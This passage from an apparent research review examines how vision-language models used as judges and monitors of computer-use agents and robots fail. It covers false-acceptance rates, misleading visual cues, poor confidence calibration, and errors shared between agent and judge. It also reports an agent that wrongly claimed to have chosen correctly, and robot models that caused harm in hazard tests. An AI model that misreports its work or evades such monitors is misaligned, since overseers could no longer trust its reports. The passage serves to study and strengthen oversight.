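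A judge that relied on the colour convention would wrongly conclude that the agent had cancelled. It has to match the position of the click to the label on the button. The label is a better cue than colour here, although models probably used familiar labels as a shortcut in diagrams. Colour still matters for other questions, since a highlight often marks the button that the Enter key will press.

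In a paired test, the judge would identify which of two buttons deletes a file. Swapping only the buttons' colours should not change its answer, but swapping their labels and actions should. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. It found that web agents click larger items, and items near the top of the page, more often. The agents may have read every label correctly and still preferred the prominent items, so this does not show that prominence would mislead a judge.

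### Finding controls when the interface looks different

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can still find a control when a page looks different. The researchers took 390 steps from recorded web tasks and rendered each page in four ways: unchanged, at 70% zoom, with smaller text, and with a new visual style and shuffled buttons. Three 7-billion-parameter models had to click a control that the instruction identified either by name ("Submit") or by position (the button above "Email").

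| Model | By name (%) | By name, 70% zoom (%) | By position (%) | By position, 70% zoom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | 92.8 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9 | 83.6 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 35.0 | 29.6 |

Wang and colleagues take the effect of zoom as a sign that the models had memorised positions at a fixed scale. However, an on-screen control at 70% zoom has about half its original area, so an equally imprecise click would miss it more often.

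The new style changed whether the click was correct in 14.9% of cases. Since 320 clicks became correct and 378 became incorrect, an average score would hide this instability. The experiment changed colours, element styles and button order together, so it does not show the effect of icon style alone. Smaller text had no significant effect.

Accuracy fell far more when the instruction identified a control by its position than it did under any visual change. A model can find "Submit" by searching for the word, without using the layout. If the instruction is "above 'Email'", searching for the word leads to the wrong place, and Wang and colleagues found models clicking on matching text instead of the right control. Training can help, as GTA1, a version of UI-TARS-1.5 with further reinforcement learning on clicks, was nearly twice as accurate as UI-TARS-1.5 when controls were identified by position.

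Newer and larger models cope fairly well with visual changes. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, most of them built on GPT-5.5, on 207 web and phone tasks with and without ordinary disturbances. Changes to appearance and visibility reduced the success rate by a relative 16%, unexpected responses to clicks by 23%, ambiguous or contradictory content by 27%, and delays and interruptions by 35%. Unlike a judge with a fixed set of screenshots, these agents could look again after a mistake, and a task counted as complete if any of three attempts succeeded.

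*MPR-GUI* (2025) tested seven VLMs on equivalent interface questions in six languages. The models did worse in languages other than English, particularly on questions that required reasoning. The reason may be weaker command of those languages more than trouble with the layout.

### Noticing what changed

Judges often need to compare screenshots from before and after an action. For *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), researchers changed one visual property of one element on a web page, such as its wording, position or border. They asked 13 VLMs to list the differences between 3,900 such pairs of screenshots, and added 500 identical pairs to catch false reports. These were the five models that found the most changes:

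| Model | Changes found (%) | False reports on identical pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.4 | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5 | 0.4 |

Many of the missed changes would rarely matter to a task, so the low scores are less worrying than they look. Most models found very few changes in line spacing, and the best found only 26.7% of changes to colour gradients. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87.0% of changes that moved whole rows of text, and Claude Opus 4.7 found 70.3% of changes in wording. We would expect the opposite pattern if the models attended mainly to appearance. Still, a judge that missed three wording changes in ten could make serious mistakes. The test also didn't include changes of state, such as a ticked box becoming unticked.

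An ordinary program can find what changed between two screenshots, so that the VLM only has to interpret the changes. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes a method that compares the screenshots pixel by pixel, draws boxes around the changed regions and marks where the agent clicked.

### How often judges accept failed runs

For a judge, the false-acceptance rate is

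$$\frac{\text{failed runs that the judge accepts}}{\text{all failed runs}}.$$

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three judges with human labels on two sets of web tasks, with 140 and 106 runs. WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots and adds a list of the agent's actions. The paper's own Universal Verifier writes criteria from the task alone, then selects screenshots for each criterion. It also checks separately for side effects, such as an item the agent added to a shopping cart without being asked.

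| Judge | Language model | Failures accepted, first set (%) | Failures accepted, second set (%) | Successes rejected, first set (%) | Successes rejected, second set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45 | 60 | 24 | 12 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10 | 28 | 44 | 18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22 | 40 | 33 | 12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7 | 26 | 57 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 31 |

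Rosset and colleagues credit the verifier's design more than its language model, but their figures show that both mattered. Switching WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2 removed most of its false acceptances on the first set and about half on the second, although the new judge also rejected more successes.

The second set is the fairer test because the researchers developed their verifier on the first, but it is small. The published rates imply about 88 failures and 18 successes, so the verifier's 8% is about seven of the failed runs.

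The human labels are imperfect too. On the second set, the verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. After reading its reasoning, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed errors they had missed or deferred to the verifier.

Some papers instead report precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected expert labels for 1,302 web runs and found that none of their 12 judges exceeded 70% precision. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had 69.8% precision and accepted 83.1% of the successful runs. Because precision depends partly on how often the agents succeed, this judge would have accepted 18% of the failed runs if a third of all runs had succeeded, and 36% if half had succeeded. Stricter judges reject more successful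 runs. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced WebJudge, reports 82.0% precision on the same benchmark for a version using o4-mini, but that version accepted only 47.8% of the successful runs.

Side effects are harder to judge. A GPT-4o mini judge in Lù and colleagues' study caught 31.9% of the runs with side effects when given the final screenshot, and 76.4% when given neither a screenshot nor any page structure. Few of its warnings were correct in either case (6.6% and 7.2%). The screenshot evidently did not help, perhaps because many side effects happen earlier and leave no trace on the final screen. *AgentHorizon* found that eleven newer models still struggled to detect missed constraints and unintended side effects in long runs that otherwise looked complete, and that tools did not consistently help.

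Other evaluations are more favourable. *Are We Done Yet?* (2025) found that most VLMs classified task completion accurately against human labels. In the pilot study for RealGUINoise, GPT-5.5 agreed with people on 94% of completion verdicts and 97% of safety verdicts. But agreement depends heavily on which runs are judged. WebVoyager's judge originally agreed with people on 85% of tasks, but it was right on only 48% of Rosset and colleagues' second set. *CUAAudit* also found that models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how well their stated confidence matched their results, so a judge's confidence is not always a good guide to its errors.

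### How much of the error is visual

Misread screenshots cause only some of these mistakes. *CUARewardBench* (2025) attributes 30.2% of judges' errors to visual understanding and 35.8% to reasoning. Visual errors can also occur when the screenshot doesn't show the necessary evidence. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a judge wrongly accepted some steps when another window covered the part of the screen that would have shown the failure.

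A judge can also fail because it doesn't find the relevant evidence. *EVIDENT* (2026) compared a judge given raw screenshots with the same judge given evidence that a separate step had extracted. The judge's agreement with people ranged from 58% to 72% with the screenshots and from 89% to 97% with the extracted evidence.

### Using page code and logs instead

Judges might avoid many of these errors by not working from pixels at all. Browsers and operating systems maintain an accessibility tree, a structured list of controls with their roles, names and states, which screen readers use. For the dialogue above, the tree would normally list a "Delete" button and a "Cancel" button, whatever their colours. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a form field takes over 100 lines of page code but only a few lines in the tree. Judges can also use logs to see the agent's actions, and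 files and databases to see what it saved.

Some evidence supports this approach. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), a judge that received the accessibility tree at every step agreed with the majority of human raters 93.75% of the time. *BrowserArena* (2025) asked judges to choose the better of two agents or call a tie. In a comparison using only 25 tasks, GPT-4o agreed with people 79% of the time when given a text record, 68% when given text and images, and 48% when given images alone.

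Lù and colleagues found that GPT-4o was only slightly more precise as a judge with the final accessibility tree (69.8%) than with the final screenshot (68.1%). If misreading the screen had caused most of its errors, the tree should have helped more. A judge that relies on text can also repeat the agent's mistake. In one case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column, but the agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had chosen correctly. A judge without the screenshots accepted the claim.

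Accessibility trees are often incomplete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, examined a 2024 collection of Android screens and found that 57% of images and controls with no visible text had a description. For input controls, such as text fields and switches, the figure was 27%. The "Delete" button has visible text, so this gap would not affect it, but a dustbin icon with no text might appear in the tree as a button with no name. Benchmarks may understate the problem, because the icons and buttons people used in the recorded tasks had descriptions more often than others on the same screens.

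The tree can also differ from the display. *Tactile* (2026) reports out-of-date entries, off-screen controls, and listed actions that do not reliably work. A log may record a click that had no effect. Some recorded runs contain no tree, so the judge has only the screenshots and the agent's own account.

The screen and the stored data can differ without either being wrong, as when a document displays an edit that the agent never saved. *VeriCUA* therefore records the source and time of each piece of evidence. It treats the agent's report as a claim to check, and does not accept a screenshot taken before a click as proof of what the click did. The table compares its false-acceptance rates with those of an ordinary VLM judge and a model-written script that checks the application's data.

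| Tasks | VLM judge (%) | Script (%) | VeriCUA (%) | Runs VeriCUA left undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 15.4 | 16.9 | 7.7 | 18 |
| Desktop | 27.9 | 25.9 | 13.9 | 22 |
| Scientific software | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 30 |

The scripts did little better than the VLM judge, partly because some looked for the data in the wrong place. VeriCUA's rates are lower partly because it left some cases undecided, and the researchers counted those as rejections.

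These rates are measured against the benchmarks' own checking programs, which make mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures and found that a substantial share of the verdicts were wrong. When a checker wrongly fails a run, a judge that correctly accepts it is counted as making a false acceptance, so the true rates may be lower.

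On the phone tasks, VeriCUA decided more cases when it could read files and application data than when it could only inspect the screen, with no increase in false acceptances. But adding a visual check to three checks based on code and structured data raised both agreement with the benchmark and the share of runs decided to 87%. The visual check also helped when the researchers held the total number of checks constant.

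## Physical layouts: rooms, machines and robots

A judge checking work on a computer can often read files or logs instead of screenshots, but a room usually has no such record. If a robot reports that it has stacked some crates safely, a VLM judge may have only a camera image to check the report against.

### Five judgements about safety

| Judgement | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Will a stack of crates stay up? | Whether the centre of mass of the crates above each contact lies over that contact |
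| Clearance | Can a trolley pass between two machines? | The width of the gap compared with the width of the trolley |
| Containment | Will a leaking chemical stay in its tray? | Whether the tray's walls are unbroken and high enough |
| Blocked exits | Can people leave by the fire door? | Whether there is a clear path to the door and room for it to open |
| Reach | Can a child get at the medicine? | The bottle's height and distance, and anything the child could climb |

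The answers depend on shapes and positions, but surfaces affect how well a picture shows them. For example, a photograph of a clean, closed glass door mostly shows the corridor behind it, much as a photograph of an open doorway would. Only small features, such as the handle, the hinges and faint reflections, show that the door is closed. A robot that relied on the view of the corridor would drive into the glass.

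### Support and clearance

*From Diagnosis to Improvement* (2025) tests whether VLMs can tell if a simulated stack of two to six objects will fall. It reports that accuracy depended more on the size of the language model than on the image encoder.

Training can greatly improve such judgements, but the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of image. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026), a trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B was 94.3% accurate on the kind of computer-generated block tower it had trained on, but only 60% accurate on photographs of real towers. The change in appearance may not fully explain the drop, because the top block was always displaced in the training pictures, and real towers can be unstable in other ways.

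The best test of clearance is *CueClash* (Dan, 2026), which used computer-generated scenes of plain coloured blocks, balls, cylinders and cones. One question was whether an object would fit between two others. Nearby things look bigger, so an object close to the camera can appear too wide for a distant gap that it would easily pass through. In one picture, a cube was 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, but in the scene the gap was about 1.7 times as wide as the cube. Dan chose the questions so that comparing widths in the picture would give the right answer exactly half the time.

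| Model | Picture gives the right answer (%) | Looks too wide but fits (%) | Looks narrow enough but does not fit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 53 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95 | 57 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 20 | 47 |

The last column matters most for safety, because a wrong answer there means approving a path that ends in a collision. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash made that mistake more than half the time. Each of the last two columns covers only 30 questions, and the models ran at low reasoning effort. With high effort, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the two misleading kinds combined rose from 33% to 57%. Dan did not test people on these pictures.

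These errors come from a spatial shortcut, which is judging by the size of things in the picture. They don't come from a reliance on surface appearance, because the blocks had no misleading texture. Photographs can cause similar errors. Dan asked the same models which of two objects was closer to a third, and their accuracy was 19 to 48 points lower when the object that looked closer was really farther away.

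### Laboratory instruments with plain surfaces

Before judging whether a robot can reach a machine, a VLM may have to recognise the machine. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *BioVLN*, built simulated biomedical laboratories in which a robot must reach the side of an instrument that people use. They define three zones: the instrument's body, a clearance of 0.25 metres around it, and a space in front from which someone can operate it. The robot's target is

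$$g = c + f\,(d + \delta),$$

where $c$ is the instrument's centre, $f$ is the direction its usable side faces, $d$ is the distance from the centre to that side, and $\delta$ is an approach distance of 0.5 to 0.9 metres. Standing behind a refrigerator would therefore be the wrong place to stop, however close the robot was.

A robot guided partly by GPT-4o often failed to reach its target. To find out why, Liu and colleagues showed the August 2024 version of the model 30 views of six instruments and asked it to name them. It got four right. The researchers also counted the distinct colours on each instrument's surface.

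| Instrument | Colours | Correct, default rendering | Correct, better lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety cabinet | 12,600–14,900 | 3 of 3 | not reported |
| Micropipette | 1,800–19,800 | 1 of 6 | not reported |
| Centrifuge | 1,900–14,000 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Incubator | 6,100–7,600 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Refrigerator | 1,000–1,800 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Waste bin | 1–2 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Recognition correlated strongly with the number of colours (r = 0.84). Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had knowledge of the instruments but couldn't recognise them because their surfaces had too little texture.

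With only six instruments, the correlation depends heavily on the biosafety cabinet, which accounts for three of the four correct answers. The cabinet also had visible vents and door seams, which are part of its structure, and warning labels, which may have helped GPT-4o by giving it words to read. The number of colours may therefore be a proxy for how much of the instrument was visible.

The lighting results support this explanation. The default rendering had no lighting, so it lacked the shading that shows three-dimensional form. Adding lights and correcting the brightness helped GPT-4o recognise the incubator and the centrifuge, although their shapes and materials had not changed. A waste bin in one or two colours is almost a silhouette, so GPT-4o's answer of "gray square" describes it reasonably well. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to identify the same pictures.

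Their evidence that GPT-4o knew the instruments is also weak. In the test without pictures, they gave it each instrument's label and asked it to name the instrument. It could do this by repeating the label, without knowing what, for example, an incubator looks like.

### Realistic textures and robot rewards

Rendering style can also affect what a robot learns. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP to provide the reward for a simulated humanoid robot. CLIP turned each image of the robot into a list of numbers $v$, and a description such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" into another list $t$. The reward was their similarity,

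$$R = \frac{t \cdot v}{\lVert t \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The trained robot knelt successfully in 36% of trials with the simulator's original colours. More realistic colours for the robot and its background raised this to 91%, and moving the camera as well raised it to 100%. The robot's body and task stayed the same, so the images affected how useful CLIP's reward was. In a simpler simulation, a car learned to drive up a hill only after the researchers gave both realistic textures. But the reward worked for balancing a pole without any such change.

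As with the laboratory instruments, the new colours may have helped partly by making the robot easier to see. Even with the new colours, the robot put its hands on its hips in only 64% of trials and never learned to cross its arms. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish these poses from ordinary standing. They also found that the robot learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models.

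Researchers have since trained reward models specifically for robots. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites several that track progress through a task or learn from artificial failures. According to *Learning Invariant Rewards for Real-World Robotics* (2026), reward models trained on large sets of robot demonstrations still tend to misjudge scenes that mean the same thing but look different. *RoboReward* (2026) found that current VLMs were far worse at rewarding robot tasks than at rewarding image or text tasks.

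Even a realistic picture may not show important details. *RARM* (2026), which presents another reward model, warns that small changes in contact or grip stability may be hard to detect from colour images, and suggests adding depth or touch sensors.

Models that control robots directly can learn shortcuts too. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes robots trained on tasks whose scenes differed slightly, for example in the background. When the scene and the instruction later conflicted, the robot did the task that matched the scene. *SAFECAST* (2026) includes a suitable paired test for a system that detects robot failures. The test changes the lighting, or replaces the tabletop with a surface such as white marble, but keeps the objects, their positions and the task the same.

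### Recognising hazards and acting on them

Hazard tests are closer to the work of a safety judge, but most don't separate structure from appearance. In *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), VLMs moved through simulated homes and reported hazards. The best model scored 34.7% on a measure that penalises both missed hazards and false reports, while a person scored 98.0%. The models missed hazards much more often than they reported false ones. *TSHA* (2026) tested 22 VLMs on 64 types of indoor hazard and also found substantial weaknesses.

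Newer models seem to recognise most hazards when asked about them. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLMs in 91 simulated household scenes where following an instruction would cause harm. In one scene, the instruction is to close a microwave, but a cat is in the way of the door. The researchers first asked each model whether the instruction was risky, then separately gave it control of a robot arm. In some runs, the robot neither caused harm nor refused because of the danger.

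| Model | Called the instruction risky (%) | Refused because of the danger (%) | Caused harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 23.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 26.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 63.4 |
| Average of all 12 | 87.3 | 27.3 | 37.4 |

The scores in the first column may overstate how well the models recognise risk, because the researchers asked this question only about hazardous instructions. A model that called everything risky would score 100%. Even so, GPT-6 Astra correctly said that closing the microwave was risky, but hit the cat when given control of the arm.

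Chang and colleagues also examined what the models wrote during the 1,224 harmful runs. The model never mentioned the victim or the hazard in 48.7% of these runs, and mentioned them but got them wrong in only 8.7%, for example by saying that a lit stove was off. Misperception may be more common than that, since a model that overlooked the cat would not mention it. But the answers to the direct question suggest that many of these failures were lapses of attention while acting. Reminding the models that the people and animals were living beings reduced the rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%.

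Hazards that depended on reach were among the hardest for the models to handle. In the poisoning scenes, the models were told to put medicine or a cleaning product next to food, or within reach of a baby or kitten. They caused harm in 61.1% of these runs and refused in only 6.7%. They probably recognised the bottle and the baby, but placing one near the other looks harmless unless the model considers what might happen next.

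Models may still fail to reason about a scene's structure when it is described to them in writing. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) gave models lists of the objects in a laboratory and the relations between them. Adding information about hazards to the lists helped LLaVA but made the other models perform worse. According to the paper, this suggests that the models had memorised shortcuts instead of reasoning about the structure.

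### Depth sensors and three-dimensional models

A depth sensor measures distances that a model would otherwise have to infer from a picture. Dan tested how much this helps by giving the models extra information about each scene. The table shows their accuracy across all five kinds of question, including whether objects touched and which one was taller.

| Information added to the picture | Claude Opus 5.5 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Gemini 3.6 Flash (%) |
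|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 78 | 82 |
| Depth map, as a second image | 87 | 79 | 80 |
| Depth of each object, as text | 89 | 89 | 84 |
| Map of the scene from above | 93 | 93 | 92 |
| Ground coordinates, as text | 96 | 94 | 93 |

A depth image made little difference, perhaps because the models still had to work out the layout from it. Maps and coordinates supplied the layout directly. When Dan replaced the picture with coordinates and exact definitions of the relations, the models answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly, so they could make these judgements once they had the layout. In open models, information about the layout reached the language model but did not reliably appear in its answers, as also happened with slant from texture.

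These results show what a perfect three-dimensional model could offer, because the coordinates came from the simulator and had no measurement errors or missing objects. A real system has to find the objects first. *SEAR* (2026) tested language models that write programs to control robots. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which cannot process images, used a separate program to outline objects and a depth image to locate them. On the hardest set of tasks it succeeded 23.1% of the time, compared with 18.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which can process images. But DeepSeek did worse than Gemini on two easier sets, and it had no alternative when the outlining program missed an object. Gemini looked at an image in only 2% of its runs, so the comparison barely tests whether vision helps.

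In BioVLN, a robot that explored using depth measurements alone reached its instrument in 74.4% of runs in one set of laboratories, compared with 19.4% for a robot guided partly by GPT-4o. This comparison probably overstates the value of depth, because all of the depth-guided robot's successful routes were as short as possible. A robot searching for an instrument would normally take some wrong turns, so this one probably knew where its target was. It could also reach its target without keeping a safe distance from instruments. In a more crowded laboratory, it succeeded in 87.5% of runs but spent 70.3% of its steps within half a metre of an instrument, which a judge that saw only where the robot stopped would miss.

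Depth measurements can also be wrong. In *When Depth Lies*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs on photographs with mirrors, glass and other reflective surfaces. One task was to judge whether moving in a given direction risked a collision. Adding a depth map reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on this task from 52.6% to 36.0%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a set of 175 questions, which would mean about 29 fewer correct answers. "Not sure" was one of the options, so some of the new errors may have been cautious answers rather than false assurances of safety.

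In ordinary scenes, adding depth maps lowered the accuracy of four models by less than one point each, so an extra image alone does not seem to confuse models much. People made better use of the depth maps, which raised their accuracy across all questions in the reflective scenes from 85.0% to 90.7%.

Yin and colleagues explain that a depth sensor may miss a transparent object entirely or measure the distance to whatever is behind it. The camera and the depth sensor could therefore both indicate a clear path at the closed glass door, and a three-dimensional model built from their data would contain the same mistake. Ultrasonic sensors can detect the door because sound bounces off glass.

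## When a perceptual weakness becomes an oversight failure

Suppose a robot loads a cutting machine and swings the guard shut. A VLM judge then decides from a photograph whether the machine may start. The guard is closed if its edge meets the frame, and a lamp beside it normally turns green when that happens. One day the lamp sticks on green while the guard is still a few centimetres open.

The machine will start with its guard open only if four conditions hold:

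1. The deciding fact is structural. Here it is the gap between the guard and the frame.
2. The usual appearance cue is absent or wrong. As long as the lamp works, a judge that looks only at the lamp gives the right answer.
3. The judge does not signal doubt. If it answered "cannot tell", someone else could look.
4. Nothing else catches the error. Many machines have an interlock, a switch that cuts the power while the guard is open, whatever the photograph shows.

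Most tests with silhouettes or odd textures create the first two conditions on purpose, so they can't show how often those conditions occur in real work. Few let the model express doubt, and almost none include another safeguard.

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first three conditions together. Eight VLMs saw simulated rooms containing two objects of the same kind, such as two chairs, and had to compare the objects' sizes or say they couldn't tell. Moving the camera towards one object made the picture suggest a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 gave that answer 61.1% of the time, answered correctly 15.6% of the time and said it couldn't tell 16.7% of the time. From an undistorted view, it was right 65.7% of the time. The misleading cue was apparent size, as in Dan's tests of gaps, so these errors do not show a reliance on colour or texture.

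The effect also occurred with real photographs. For 30 of 35 pairs of real objects, GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers when the pair was shown from two viewpoints, each time choosing the object that looked bigger. At least one answer in each contradiction must be wrong, whatever the true sizes.

### Why the mix of hazards matters

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100 hazards, some look ordinary to the judge and others look unusual, meaning that they lack the appearance it relies on. The judge misses 5% of the ordinary-looking ones and 40% of the unusual-looking ones. If $u$ of the hazards look unusual, the expected number of misses is

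$$0.05(100-u) + 0.40u = 5 + 0.35u.$$

The table compares this judge with a steadier one that misses 10% of both kinds.

| Hazards that look unusual | Missed by the first judge | Missed by the steadier judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 6.75 | 10 |
| 50 of 100 | 22.5 | 10 |

The first judge misses more than three times as many hazards in the second row as in the first, although its ability has not changed. A developer who tested both judges on the first mix would choose the wrong one for a site with the second mix. The steadier judge is better whenever more than about 14 hazards in 100 look unusual.

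The mix of ordinary-looking and unusual-looking hazards also determines which improvements are worthwhile. When half of the hazards look unusual, halving the first judge's miss rate on ordinary-looking hazards prevents 1.25 misses, while halving it on unusual-looking ones prevents 10. A higher average score on ordinary pictures may therefore do little for safety.

Hazards may look unusual more often than safe scenes do, because many come from faults, damage and improvised repairs. But some unusual sights, such as smoke, make a hazard easier to notice, and some hazards look ordinary, such as a relief valve on the wrong side of a drawing. The share of hazards that look unusual has to be worked out from the site's own records.

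This calculation leaves out false alarms, which can make a judge useless even if it never misses a hazard. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tested whether a VLM could tell when construction workers were at risk of being struck by an excavator. In one run, the model reported a hazard in 88.2% of the images where the worker was far from the machine, so people would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

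### Judges that perceive an error and still approve it

A judge usually receives text, such as an agent's report, along with the picture, and it can rely more on the text than on the picture. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs to choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. GPT-4o agreed with people's choices 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it.

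The judges tended to favour the more detailed answer, even when the detail was wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points lower when people preferred the less detailed answer, which happened in 32% of cases. These figures imply that GPT-4o was right about 85% of the time when people preferred the more detailed answer and 26% of the time when they preferred the less detailed one. If the two kinds of case were equally common, its accuracy would be about 56%. When Zou and colleagues balanced the cases this way, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. This is the same effect as in the hazard calculation, except that the misleading cue here was in the text.

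Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated failures of perception from failures to use what the judge had perceived. They changed a visual detail in a correct answer, such as a colour or a count, then asked the judge to compare the two versions and, separately, asked it about that detail directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the false version in 30.5% of cases. In 14.0% of all cases it also got the direct question wrong, but in 16.4% it got the direct question right and still preferred the false answer, so better perception alone would fix only about half of its errors. For a judge trained on pairs like these, the two error rates were lower, at 6.7% and 7.6%.

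Changes in appearance can also affect a judge's scores. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had eight VLMs score how well generated images matched their descriptions. Brightening the images or adding black borders often raised their average score, although the content was the same. Most of these increases were modest, so they would change a decision mainly when a score was already near the pass mark. The study did not test whether judges approved unsafe work.

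### Confidence when the picture misleads

A judge's confidence can help catch its errors if it is lower when the answer is wrong. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, asked VLMs to state their confidence in each answer. They sorted the answers into ten confidence bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. On a broad set of picture questions, the average gap was 32 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 5 points for o3, a model trained to reason with images. Most of the models were overconfident. GPT-4.1's gap was also larger when problems were given as pictures (22 points) than when the same problems were given as text (13 points).

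A judge's confidence can match its accuracy on average and still not show which answers to check, as when it always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. *Sharper Frames, Worse Rooms* (2026) found a similar problem when Claude Sonnet 5 estimated room dimensions from images. In 189 attempts, the model gave only four confidence values, from 25% to 40%, and they had no useful relation to its errors.

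A VLM's stated confidence may not depend on what it perceived. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) replaced parts of a VLM's working, such as its description of the image or its reasoning, with quite different versions. The stated confidence often changed very little, and training intended to improve calibration made this more common.

Giving the judge a clear way to decline may work better. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added increasingly thick fog to photographs and asked five small models to identify an object from four options. When visibility was about two metres, the models did no better than guessing, but four of them still stated average confidences between 61% and 100%. When the options included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the models chose it more often as their accuracy fell. One model was slower to decline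 when the option said only "I don't know".

A misleading picture may look perfectly clear, which makes it harder to notice than fog. In the experiment with the two chairs, GPT-5.4 picked the most useful of five other views 70.9% of the time when asked to. When it had to decide for itself whether to answer or request another view, it succeeded only 28.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on such cases. The trained model almost never followed the misleading picture, but it abstained on 86.2% of these questions and answered 13.8% correctly. Abstaining is safer than answering wrongly, but someone else would have to decide most cases.

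### Errors that the judge and the agent share

If the robot and its judge both use VLMs, the mistake that made the robot leave the guard open may also make the judge approve the open guard. Suppose each is wrong in about 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in about 1% of cases, and the judge catches about 90% of the robot's errors. The judge catches fewer if the two tend to be wrong in the same cases.

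*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap in errors between GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku on about 17,000 questions about photographs. A question counted as an error only if a model got it wrong all three times. For each pair of models, both were wrong on 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one got wrong. With an overlap of one-third, the robot and the judge in the example would both be wrong in 5% of cases, so the judge could miss half of the robot's errors.

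The measured overlap may be too high, because a mistake in the answer key can be counted as an error that every model shares. Hou and colleagues also found that 71% to 76% of shared errors were of the same type for both models, such as miscounting. Some of that agreement would occur by chance if a few types of error were very common.

Using a judge from another company may help only a little. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 open VLMs from eight families. The average correlation between models' results on individual questions was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Depending on the question set, the 17 models carried about as much information as 2.5 to 3.6 independent ones. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it. The results are correlated partly because some questions are hard for every model. But *Vision Verification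 Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low correlations between the errors of different architectures on college-level questions, so the correlation seems to depend on the task.

Research on language models that judge text points the same way as Bugaud's. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts $n$ judges with an average correlation of $r$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

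$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r} = \frac{10}{1+9\times0.21} \approx 3.5.$$

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), language models acting as judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

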